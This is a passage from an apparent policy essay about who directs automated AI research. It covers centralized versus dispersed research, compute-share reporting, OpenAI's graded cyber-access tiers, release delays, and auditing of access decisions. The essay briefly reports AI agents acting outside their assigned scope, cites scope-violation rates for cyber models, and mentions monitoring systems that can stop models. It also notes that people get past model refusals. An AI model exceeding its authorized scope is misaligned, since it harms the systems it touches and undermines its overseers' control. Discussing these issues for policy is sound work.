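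Retailing provides some support. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of the market has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

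Research is very different from running a bakery chain, whose headquarters knows what counts as success and can see each shop's sales every evening. A laboratory may not learn for years whether it chose the right project. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves say local decisions may keep an advantage during periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. They also note that AI systems do worst on rare cases with little data. A new line of research is close to the extreme example of such a case. Still, they expect these exceptions to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

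For science, much depends on whether AI can learn research judgment. Polanyi thought nobody could fully write down the methods of scientific inquiry, so scientists had to pass them on from master to apprentice, as craftsmen do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI increasingly extracts this kind of unwritten skill from records of experts at work.

The evidence so far is mixed. In the NeurIPS test, agents gave up sensible hypotheses too soon, which suggests they had not learned when to persist, as an experienced supervisor has. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two ideas with a measurable result is easier than deciding which problems deserve a decade of work, but a planner with good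 predictions of this kind could still avoid many poor investments.

Some discoveries would remain unpredictable even to planners with better judgment. An AI adviser in 1900 could have read every physics paper and still not recommended relativity as a route to a weapon, because the other necessary discoveries had not yet been made. But AI could greatly help planners respond faster to surprises.

Millions of automated researchers in one data centre might fit Polanyi's jigsaw analogy better than human scientists do. They could see every new result immediately, whereas people have to wait for a journal or a conference. The owner could let each of them follow whatever lead looked most promising. But the more freedom the owner gave them, the less control it would have over which technologies came first. If it ordered them all to work on vaccines, it could miss a discovery in another field that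 would have made the vaccines easier to design.

Polanyi says it makes no difference whether research money comes from a few sources or many, as long as those who distribute it follow scientific opinion about the best people and subjects. One wealthy owner could therefore satisfy him by letting independent scientists decide what to do with its automated researchers. He objects to a few people choosing what gets researched. Concentrated ownership usually leads to this, though it does not have to.

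### Why discovery may need many independent attempts

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey uses history to defend dispersed decision-making. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that breakthroughs come from widening the range of experiments, while centralized systems are better at improving what they already have.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first astronaut, but it fell behind in computing, where the centrally controlled city of Zelenograd could not match the many competing companies of Silicon Valley. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving production processes. Japan's coordinated industries then stalled when the most important innovation moved to software. In the United States, antitrust action against IBM and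 AT&T opened markets to newcomers who helped build the internet.

These countries differed in many other ways, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of central control. One of Frey's examples from AI is also out of date. He observed that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored about 5 per cent on the ARC reasoning benchmark. Later models have scored far higher on the first version of that benchmark, though we cannot tell from their scores how much of the improvement came from more computing and how much from new ideas.

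His distinction between improvement and exploration is still useful for defences. Making air filters cheaper or building spare vaccine factories doesn't require a breakthrough, and Japan's record suggests that coordinated organizations can be very good at such work. But a defence against a new kind of attack may depend on an idea that most experts would reject.

Suppose each decision-maker has an independent 20 per cent chance of recognizing a valuable idea. A single planner would fund it 20 per cent of the time, but at least one of ten independent funders would do so 89 per cent of the time. The same calculation underlies the unilateralist's curse, since one optimist is enough to start a project. That is dangerous if the project could cause a pandemic, but an advantage if the worst outcome is some wasted money.

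It therefore makes sense to set different rules for different projects. Joint decisions suit research that could cause irreversible harm, while many independent choices suit cheap and harmless attempts at defence. A central project could imitate independent funders by dividing part of its capacity among ten panels, as long as the panels could fund ideas the project's leaders disliked. But the leaders might struggle to keep allowing this while other urgent projects were short of computing power.

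Leaders also need a way to tell whether the research is going well, and people will try to score highly on whatever the leaders measure. Frey describes Chinese officials who pursued patent counts and ended up with registries full of low-value filings. An ambitious manager with automated researchers could produce millions of such filings.

### How independent researchers crowd together

Even a large number of independent researchers will not explore widely if they all have reason to work on the same thing. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this happens.

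Suppose ten laboratories can each spend a year on either a profitable drug or a broad vaccine. Society would gain 200 from the drug and 100 from the vaccine. Each laboratory has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, and a second success on the same product adds nothing. If k laboratories work on the drug, the expected gain to society is

200 × (1 − 0.7^k) + 100 × (1 − 0.7^(10 − k)).

The expected benefit to society is highest when six laboratories work on the drug and four on the vaccine. But a laboratory choosing for itself cares about its own chance of winning the patent. If k laboratories work on the drug, each with a 30% chance of success, and those that succeed are equally likely to get the patent, each can expect 200 × (1 − 0.7^k)/k. Too many laboratories choose the drug because each counts taking the prize from a competitor as a gain, although society gains nothing when one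 winner replaces another.

| Who decides | Laboratories on the drug | Laboratories on the vaccine | Expected gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner who knows both values | 6 | 4 | 252 |
| Ten competitors who could collect the full value of either product | 8 | 2 | 239 |
| Ten competitors who could collect only half the value of the vaccine | 10 | 0 | 194 |
| One company that owns all ten and could collect only half the value of the vaccine | 7 | 3 | 249 |
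| A planner who thinks the vaccine is worth a quarter of its true value | 8 | 2 | 239 |

Competition does only modest harm when laboratories can collect the full value of what they invent. The loss is large when the developer can collect only half of the vaccine's value, because then nobody works on it. Such a shortfall is likely for a product that also protects people who never buy it.

The single company does much better than the ten competitors, though it wants profit just as much, because it gains nothing by racing itself. This favours concentrating research capacity. However, the comparison assumes that the company would keep all ten laboratories open, and it would have less reason to do so without competitors. A planner could do better still, but only with good information. If the planner badly underestimates the vaccine, the result for society is the same as with competitors who could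 collect the full value of either product.

Cheap automated research could reduce the crowding without anyone planning it. As more laboratories pursue the drug, each has a smaller chance of winning, so eventually a neglected project looks better. If the vaccine's developer collected half its value, the fourteenth laboratory would be the first to choose the vaccine. With a hundred laboratories, about twenty would work on it, and at least one would almost certainly succeed.

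This helps only if a laboratory can still cover its costs with a small chance of winning and the neglected project pays something. A defence that earns its developer nothing would attract no one, however many laboratories there were. Crowding also affects the order in which technologies are developed, even when it eventually disappears, because the vaccine has to wait until the market for the drug is full. The same process would also push some laboratories towards dangerous research that had been neglected.

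Subsidies can correct the problem without central ownership. If a government paid the vaccine's developer the half of its value that the market would not pay, two of the ten competitors would again choose the vaccine. The government would still need to estimate the vaccine's value, but it would not have to decide which laboratory should make it or how.

Economists have also studied this kind of correction for jobs. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask how to guide innovation so that it raises demand for workers and creates better-paid jobs. In their model, whether an innovation is good for workers depends on how well it complements labour, how much the affected workers earn compared with others, and how large a share labour has in producing the goods concerned. The 2021 version of the paper gives the example of intelligent assistants that make human workers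 more productive.

Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering brings greater benefits when social safety nets are less efficient. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering rise at first. Beyond a certain point they fall, and a government should rely more on redistributing income. Steering then focuses more on improving people's lives and less on making their labour productive.

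The case for steering towards protection does not weaken in the same way, because a government can compensate someone who loses a job to a badly chosen technology but cannot compensate the victims of a pandemic. A government that steers research also has to decide which aim comes first. A robot that replaces laboratory technicians might be bad for workers but excellent for getting vaccines early, so a planner could steer skilfully towards one aim and still set back the other.

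### When everyone uses the same models

The calculations so far assume that researchers make different mistakes. If ten companies rent the same AI model and it suggests the same approach to each, they may succeed or fail together.

In the model above, ten laboratories working independently on the drug have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. If they all follow one approach, the chance is only 30 per cent, the same as for a single laboratory. If they divide among three independent approaches, the chance is 66 per cent. Spreading access to a few models could therefore create many owners of research capacity but far fewer independent attempts.

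One NeurIPS project failed in much the same way with another company's model, so switching suppliers may not provide a truly different researcher either.

Frey argues that a language model trained on everything people had written by 1633 would have produced arguments that the sun goes round the earth, and one trained on nineteenth-century literature would have produced arguments that people could not fly. Most human experts would have argued the same. According to Polanyi, scientists routinely ignore results that conflict with what they believe, and the quantum theory that Max Planck proposed in 1900 took eleven years to gain final acceptance. But the scientific community also included Planck himself, who pursued an implausible idea. A model that gives everyone the most plausible answer might make it less likely that anyone does so.

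People can counteract this. Users bring their own data, questions and experience, and they can ask a model for unusual ideas or reject its first suggestion. Developers could also train models to disagree with one another. A useful experiment would be to give many research teams the same open problem, with some using one model, some several and some none, and count the distinct approaches each group tried. It would also have to measure the quality of those approaches, since having more ideas doesn't help if they are bad.

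If teams with AI converged strongly, power distributors would need to spread access and also support developers who trained models in different ways, which costs much more than buying everyone a subscription. If the teams remained varied, many users of a few models could provide much of the exploration that Polanyi and Frey want.

### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

For now, a few AI companies decide what the most capable automated researchers work on. Some of their leaders say they intend to favour defence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act, and invent new protective measures (quoted in Willison, 7 September 2026). He said this would be "a primary focus" of the company's deployment efforts.

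Pachocki's statement is about how OpenAI deploys its models. It does not specify a share of the company's computing power for protective research, or commit OpenAI to doing that research before other kinds. A company can also have several primary focuses. Pachocki called the need for defences the strongest argument he could see for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, so the promise also supports something OpenAI already had commercial reasons to do. He added, however, that nobody should use this argument to excuse recklessness.

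Automated researchers also don't always keep to what their company tells them to do. In 2026, developers' own agents sometimes acted outside their assigned scope.

Outsiders would need figures to tell whether a company kept such a promise. Four of the fourteen measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose would let outsiders compare research on making AI safe with research on making it more capable. Companies could test their AI systems separately on tasks from each kind of research, and run trials to see how much better people do at each kind with AI help. They could also ask staff on different teams how much AI speeds up their work, and report how many researchers each team employs.

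The tests and trials would show what AI could accelerate, but not what the company had chosen to accelerate. Staff surveys are easy to run, but people can misjudge their own productivity. The number of researchers on each team is objective, but it will become misleading as automation grows. For example, a company might have 100 human researchers, with 20 working on safety, and the equivalent of 1,000 automated researchers, with 20 assigned to safety. Judging by its staff list, safety would get 20 per cent of the research effort, but the true share would be less than 4 per cent.

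Computing power would be a better guide. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting how much of it a company uses for each activity, such as training, evaluation, experiments, running agents internally and serving customers. These categories don't record the purpose of the work, so an agent designing a vaccine and an agent designing a cyberattack would both count as internal use. But Chan and colleagues also propose software that would label each job on a company's computers and each agent's logs, and it seems the same software could label purposes.

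Some of those labels would be hard to assign. An agent looking for a flaw in a hospital's software does much the same work whether someone plans to repair the flaw or exploit it. A company could address this by also reporting what happened to the results, such as how many flaws its agents found, how many it reported to the software's maintainers, and how many of those were fixed within 90 days.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to survey how far AI systems influence major decisions, including which research to prioritize and how to divide computing power among teams. The surveys would show who is making these choices, since a manager who accepts nearly every AI recommendation is formally in control of the research but may not be steering it.

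Companies publish very little about how they divide their computing power among research programmes. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing even how much they used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, although the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure for the systems it covers. Outsiders can estimate the split from what companies spend, but not in enough detail to separate one research programme from another. Companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because the figures would reveal their resources and strategy to competitors.

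Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a company that put almost nothing into defence. Companies might also misreport their figures, so independent organizations would have to check them or collect some of the data themselves.

Even complete figures would cover only research on AI. They would not show whether anyone was testing air filters or whether hospitals had installed the latest security updates. But they would make promises like Pachocki's testable. If OpenAI published the share of its agents' computing power that went to protective work each quarter, outsiders could see whether that share rose after September 2026, and by how much.

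## Arrangements that divide control from access

Figures on computing power would show outsiders what a company's automated researchers work on, but wouldn't let outsiders use those researchers. Several arrangements are meant to share the benefits of automated research without giving everyone its most dangerous capabilities. A company can offer different versions of a model to different users, or wait before releasing it. A government can let one project train the best models and let competing companies sell them. Or the owner can keep the model private and publish what it discovers.

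### Deciding who gets which version

Graded access means giving users different levels of capability according to who they are and what they need it for. Most of the detailed thinking about it concerns cybersecurity, where it is supposed to give defenders a head start over attackers. A developer that considers only how criminals might use a model may also withhold it from software companies and hospitals, leaving them exposed when attackers get something similar elsewhere.

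A developer can choose among three approaches, depending on how dangerous the model is. It can promote access to a low-risk model by publishing the weights or paying defenders to use it. This makes most sense when open models are already as good.

The developer of a riskier model can offer tiers of access. Makers of operating systems and security products might get nearly full access. Independent researchers might get a version that writes a demonstration attack to prove that a flaw is real but refuses to plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else would get a version that refuses both.

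The developer can deny access to the most dangerous models by default and make exceptions for only a few defenders. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments could use them.

The danger is hard to measure directly, so a developer can use the model's skill as a rough substitute, rated on a scale from a technical person without security training to a well-resourced state. The model's best score should set the limit, so a model with an apprentice's skill at most tasks and a state's skill at one should face the restrictions for state-level models.

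The developer then has to choose which defenders get access, based on how securely each organization could use the model and how many people depend on its systems or security work. A maker of operating systems rates highly on both. A water company is just as important but may lack the staff to use the model, and an attacker might steal its login. The developer may therefore do better to give access to the water company's software supplier, although this helps only if the water company installs the supplier's updates.

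### How OpenAI's tiers have changed

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 gave defenders only a short head start, because the public soon had access to GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since built a more elaborate system for its own models.

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The term comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for measuring dangerous abilities and planning for them. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a critical model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety tests, then in early September gave Astra to a limited set of organizations, with paying customers to follow within days.

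Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted some of Astra's cyber capabilities in the broad release those customers received. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of "alpha testers", including the American government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, had full access. OpenAI declined to name the organizations. It planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, part of its cybersecurity programme, once it was confident that Astra would help defenders without creating too much risk.

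Under OpenAI's rules, the programme has two tiers above ordinary use. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to attacks, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red also covers authorized attacks on an organization's own systems, and normally only organizations can get it. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Approved organizations are not allowed to pass their access on to customers, and an administrator has to enable access for particular users or projects.

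The top tier has gained the most since October. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialized in finding and exploiting flaws, to selected Red customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that all Red customers got the older GPT-5.6 Cyber the same day and were to get the new model within weeks. The rules still required separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber in late November.

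Users in Blue, the middle tier, get fewer refusals from several older or smaller models. With the original Astra, they get fewer refusals only inside an organization that also has Red approval, and with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, Blue makes no difference. Blue has therefore mostly not expanded access to Astra as planned, and individual researchers have no normal way to use OpenAI's best models for advanced security work.

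The difference between the tiers is large. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in one test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber succeeded at 95 per cent of them and failed only one. These figures imply that the test had about 20 tasks.

OpenAI had reasons to become stricter. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that the new limits obstruct some legitimate research, and that GPT-6.2 is less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work.

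The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays complaints from security researchers that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint will get stronger as open models improve, because OpenAI can restrict only its own models.

### What graded access cannot guarantee

The tiers differ more in which requests a model refuses than in what it can do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol performed best on a difficult test of turning a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model, at the same time. Someone who gets past an ordinary model's refusals may therefore obtain much of what OpenAI meant to reserve for approved users. According to Infobae, the GPT-6.2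 models resisted such attempts less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and OpenAI adjusted their limits in response.

Approving a trustworthy person also doesn't ensure that the AI agent will behave. An agent allowed to test one network might attack another. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope its users set. In the company's tests, it did so 99.93 per cent of the time without special instructions, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. That reduces violations from about one in 18 tests to one in 1,400, but an organization that ran a million similar tasks could still expect about 700.

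OpenAI divides access into much finer levels for hacking than for AI research. Ordinary subscribers can use GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's first public model to reach its High threshold for self-improvement (the ability to help build better AI systems). OpenAI took its extra precautions in its own laboratory. Before expanding internal use, it isolated its research environments better and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

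A power distributor should welcome this, because people outside OpenAI get a capable research assistant. A centralizer could object that AI research is the ability that makes the others easier to obtain. As with the selective monopoly in the Forethought abstract, it might be hard to restrict that ability without making the model worse at ordinary science.

### Using the time before everyone has it

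Graded access cannot keep a capability scarce forever, because any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper to match. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that controls on large data centres can limit who trains the most advanced models at any given time. They cannot indefinitely stop people from obtaining models with an ability that is already dangerous, such as helping a beginner make smallpox. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

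Nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, nuclear controls were partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even so, the controls took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and military confrontation.

Toner does not conclude that people should give up on preventing misuse. She calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. They argued that controlling its spread blocks good uses along with bad ones and becomes less feasible as more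 developers appear.

Toner's suggestions for cybersecurity include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers get those models, and planning how to recover from major attacks. In biology, she suggests screening orders for dangerous materials, developing broad vaccines and antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

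The buffer can be lengthened either by releasing a capability later or by forecasting it sooner. Forecasting has the advantage that nobody loses access. The laboratory trial with beginners was partly a forecasting exercise, since it measured how close AI models were to a specific danger.

Suppose a water company needs 12 months to replace its insecure equipment. Researchers foresee a new hacking capability three months before the first model has it, and an open model matches that model four months later. The buffer is then seven months, so the company is exposed for five. Forecasting the capability two months earlier, releasing the open model two months later or replacing the equipment two months faster would each reduce the exposure to three months. The company can start work without anyone's permission, but a later release helps only if every developer with a comparable model also waits.

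This makes delay a weak way of holding back when companies decide separately. Governments could require all companies to wait the same amount of time. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider another option, limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given time. A limit on the best models would also give defenders more time to respond to each new capability.

Delay eventually gives outsiders more than the other arrangements do, because they get the capability itself. Until then, only the owner has it. A power distributor would want a fixed release date, so that the owner could not keep finding reasons to wait, but the hospitals might not be ready by then. If the owner instead waits until it is confident that release is safe, as OpenAI proposed to do with Astra's full cyber functions, it decides when its own monopoly ends. One compromise would be a fixed date that the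 owner could postpone only with an outside body's consent.

Toner doubts that her strategy would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. The buffer could also disappear suddenly if someone found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She does not offer the strategy as protection against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long adapted to dangerous tools but have never lived with machines more capable than themselves.

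### One trainer and many sellers

Hadshar and Davidson compared having one Western AGI project with having several, and their comparison prompted a proposal that combines the two. A single "Pre-Training Project" would train the underlying models and check whether they could cause a global catastrophe. At least six companies would then adapt the models, turn them into products, sell access and assess the safety of each use. Only the project could increase the effective computing power used for pre-training, so Western companies would not race one another to train larger models.

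The law would forbid the project to do anything else. It could not sell to the public, lobby politicians with its profits or use its AI to influence public opinion. Customers would have a choice of sellers, so anyone refused by one company could try another. This arrangement would remove some of the ways a monopoly could become too powerful.

The electricity industry in many countries has a similar structure, with one company running the grid and several selling power to households. But a project that trains the world's best AI might be able to use it to design a better AI and to outwit the regulator, which a grid operator can't do with a grid.

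An important exception in the proposal would let the project do any further training it needed for its permitted work, including training AI agents for AI research. The project would therefore own the best automated researchers in the West. The ban would cover what the project sells and whom it lobbies, but not the research capacity that could make it powerful.

Outside supervisors would have to enforce the limits, but they would have few effective penalties. Closing the project would cut off every seller's supply of new models and might let a foreign competitor take the lead, so the project's managers might not believe a threat to close it. A fine would do little to deter an organization the government could not do without. A threat to replace the managers would be more credible, as long as the government could find other people able to run the project.

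A rule could limit the project's private lead by requiring the project to give the sellers each model within, for example, 90 days of first using it internally. At today's pace, that would leave the project three months ahead. If automated research made progress ten times faster, 90 days would bring about two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and the rule would protect the sellers much less. A limit on the size of the capability gap would work better than a fixed deadline, but someone would have to measure the gap honestly.

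If the project keeps the weights and the sellers work through its computers, it can cut off any seller it disapproves of. If every seller has a copy, the project loses that power, but the weights could be stolen from at least seven places.

Finally, a ban on larger pre-training runs might not stop the sellers from racing. Companies can often improve a finished model considerably with further training, so six sellers starting from the same model could still neglect safety as each tried to make it more capable. The project could test their improved versions, but it would then decide which products reach the market, and much of the separation between control and access would disappear.

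The proposal looks most workable while the project still depends on outsiders for money, staff and chips. Its supporters acknowledge that they still need to work out whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power. Moving the automated AI researchers to a separate organization, or requiring two organizations to approve each large task, would help. Either change would slow the project down, which a centralizer might consider an advantage but a government worried about China might not.

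### Publishing the findings and keeping the model

An owner can also share what its automated researchers discover without sharing the researchers. OpenAI has done this with software flaws. According to CNA, it used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, of which 588 were new. OpenAI sent the people who maintain Linux 304 critical findings with proposed repairs.

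Millions of people who will never have access to GPT-6 Cyber can benefit from those repairs. The Linux search cost only $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each flaw with a working attack, according to TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA. An OpenAI researcher told reporters that the company now devotes a significant amount of its best computing power to repairing open-source code for free. The researcher did not say what share, so outsiders cannot compare it with what the company spends on other research.

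Reports differ on how many of the flaws have been fixed. CyberScoop reports, and The Vanguard USA repeats, that the software's owners patched them all. ETV Bharat reports that Mozilla had begun to include the fixes and that other Linux fixes were still in progress. This matters because until the fixes are finished and installed, OpenAI has working attacks on software that runs a large part of the internet. A company like OpenAI that publishes its findings knows them before anyone else and chooses when to release them.

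The people who receive the findings also need time to deal with them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and an automated researcher can send them more reports than they can read. In OpenAI's earlier Patch the Planet scheme, which more than 30 projects had agreed to join, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check each finding first. According to TestingCatalog, a website that follows AI products, they remove duplicates, reassess how serious each flaw is and help write the repair before the maintainers see the result. Automated discovery therefore still depends on skilled people, at least for now.

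Software suits this arrangement because a maintainer can check a repair without trusting OpenAI, by running the demonstration attack, installing the repair and running the attack again. A vaccine design is harder to verify, since someone has to make the vaccine and test it on people. A claim that a new training method makes AI systems safe could be even harder to verify, especially if outsiders can't examine the model the company tested it on.

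This arrangement is the strongest of them for withholding dangerous research. The owner can refuse to investigate dangerous questions, keep any harmful result secret and never let a stranger use the model. Outsiders become safer but no more powerful, since they can't investigate a question that the owner finds uninteresting or embarrassing. The dictator who develops a pathogen and its vaccine together would be just as dangerous after publishing a thousand other medical discoveries.

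Owners could give outsiders some influence by letting them choose the questions. A hospital might ask for a simulated attack on its own network and receive a report on the weaknesses, without getting access to the model that found them. Public bodies could direct research in the same way if they had a right to a share of the automated researchers' time. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could use allocations of computing power, along with prizes, tax incentives and promises to buy the results, to support safety research and treatments for neglected diseases. The owner would still refuse dangerous requests but would no longer choose all the research.

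### Who controls the person who grants access

In each arrangement, someone can still say no.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What they can hold back | What outsiders gain | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded access | The developer, user by user | Its most dangerous functions, from anyone it has not approved | Ordinary use for most people and stronger tools for some defenders | Attackers get past refusals or use open models; useful defenders miss out |
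| Delay before release | Each developer, unless governments set a common period | A new capability, usually for months | Time to prepare, and then the capability itself | A competitor releases first, or nobody uses the time |
| One trainer, many sellers | The project, its supervisors and, for each customer, the sellers | Larger training runs and unsafe models | A choice of sellers and products | The project keeps the best automated researchers and outgrows its supervisors |
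| Publishing findings | The owner | The model and any harmful result | Finished results, such as software repairs | The owner ignores important questions or keeps useful results |

Konwinski objected that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make, and the same objection applies to all of them. OpenAI wrote the framework that defines a critical model, judged that Astra met the definition, chose the first users and declined to name them. It also has a financial interest in the choice. Fortune reports that the company sees selling defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A bank can pay for such a service more easily than a rural water company.

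Outsiders would have trouble finding out if OpenAI had refused someone for a bad reason, though there is no evidence here that it has. A company could reject a competitor, a hostile journalist's security adviser or a foreign government's critics and say only that the application did not meet its requirements.

Governments could make such abuse easier to detect by requiring outside audits. Chan and colleagues propose that independent auditors could work inside some AI companies, and compare this to how the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises banks. Auditors of graded access could examine a random sample of refusals. They could also submit pairs of test applications that are identical except that one applicant has publicly criticized the company. To be useful, the auditors would need the right to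 publish their findings and someone with the authority to act on them.

Published criteria would help rejected applicants challenge a decision. OpenAI already lists the factors it considers, but not how much each one counts. Its access page gives applicants a support contact but does not mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. Publishing every check, however, could allow an attacker to prepare a false identity that passed them. A company could publish what it requires of applicants, keep its fraud detection methods secret, and let auditors see both.

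Neither remedy helps much if the government is the one abusing its power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls on the pace of AI could let a government slow research at every company except a favourite. A government that supervised graded access might similarly let its allies get the best tools first.

Several independent grantors would be harder to capture than one. If each wrongly refused, to use invented numbers, 30 per cent of honest defenders and wrongly approved 5 per cent of disguised attackers, the group's error rates would depend heavily on the rule for combining their decisions.

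| Rule | Honest defenders who fail to get access | Attackers who get access |
|---|---|---|
| One grantor decides | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of five can approve | 0.2% | 23% |
| Three of five must approve | 16% | 0.1% |

If any one of the five grantors can approve an applicant, one grantor's grudge does little harm, but an attacker has five chances to deceive someone, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. A majority vote wrongly approves and wrongly refuses fewer applicants than a single grantor does. But it refuses many more honest defenders than separate approvals would, so it is best kept for the most dangerous tools.

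The advantage depends on the grantors making different mistakes. If all five buy their background checks from the same company, or fear the same president, they may refuse the same people. Competing AI companies already make separate decisions about their own models, but a joint vote would need a new body with authority over all of them.

Even fair grantors could choose the wrong people if they considered only security. An approach designed for cyber-defence favours large organizations that many others depend on and that can protect their accounts. A court, a small newspaper or an opposition party might do badly by that standard, although each could help to restrain a government that had automated its police and officials. Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society to have timely access to AI systems that can detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. Most of this work requires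 skill at reading records and following complicated evidence, not at breaking into networks. A company could therefore give these groups its best general model, with the hacking functions turned off, as early as it gives the model to the government.
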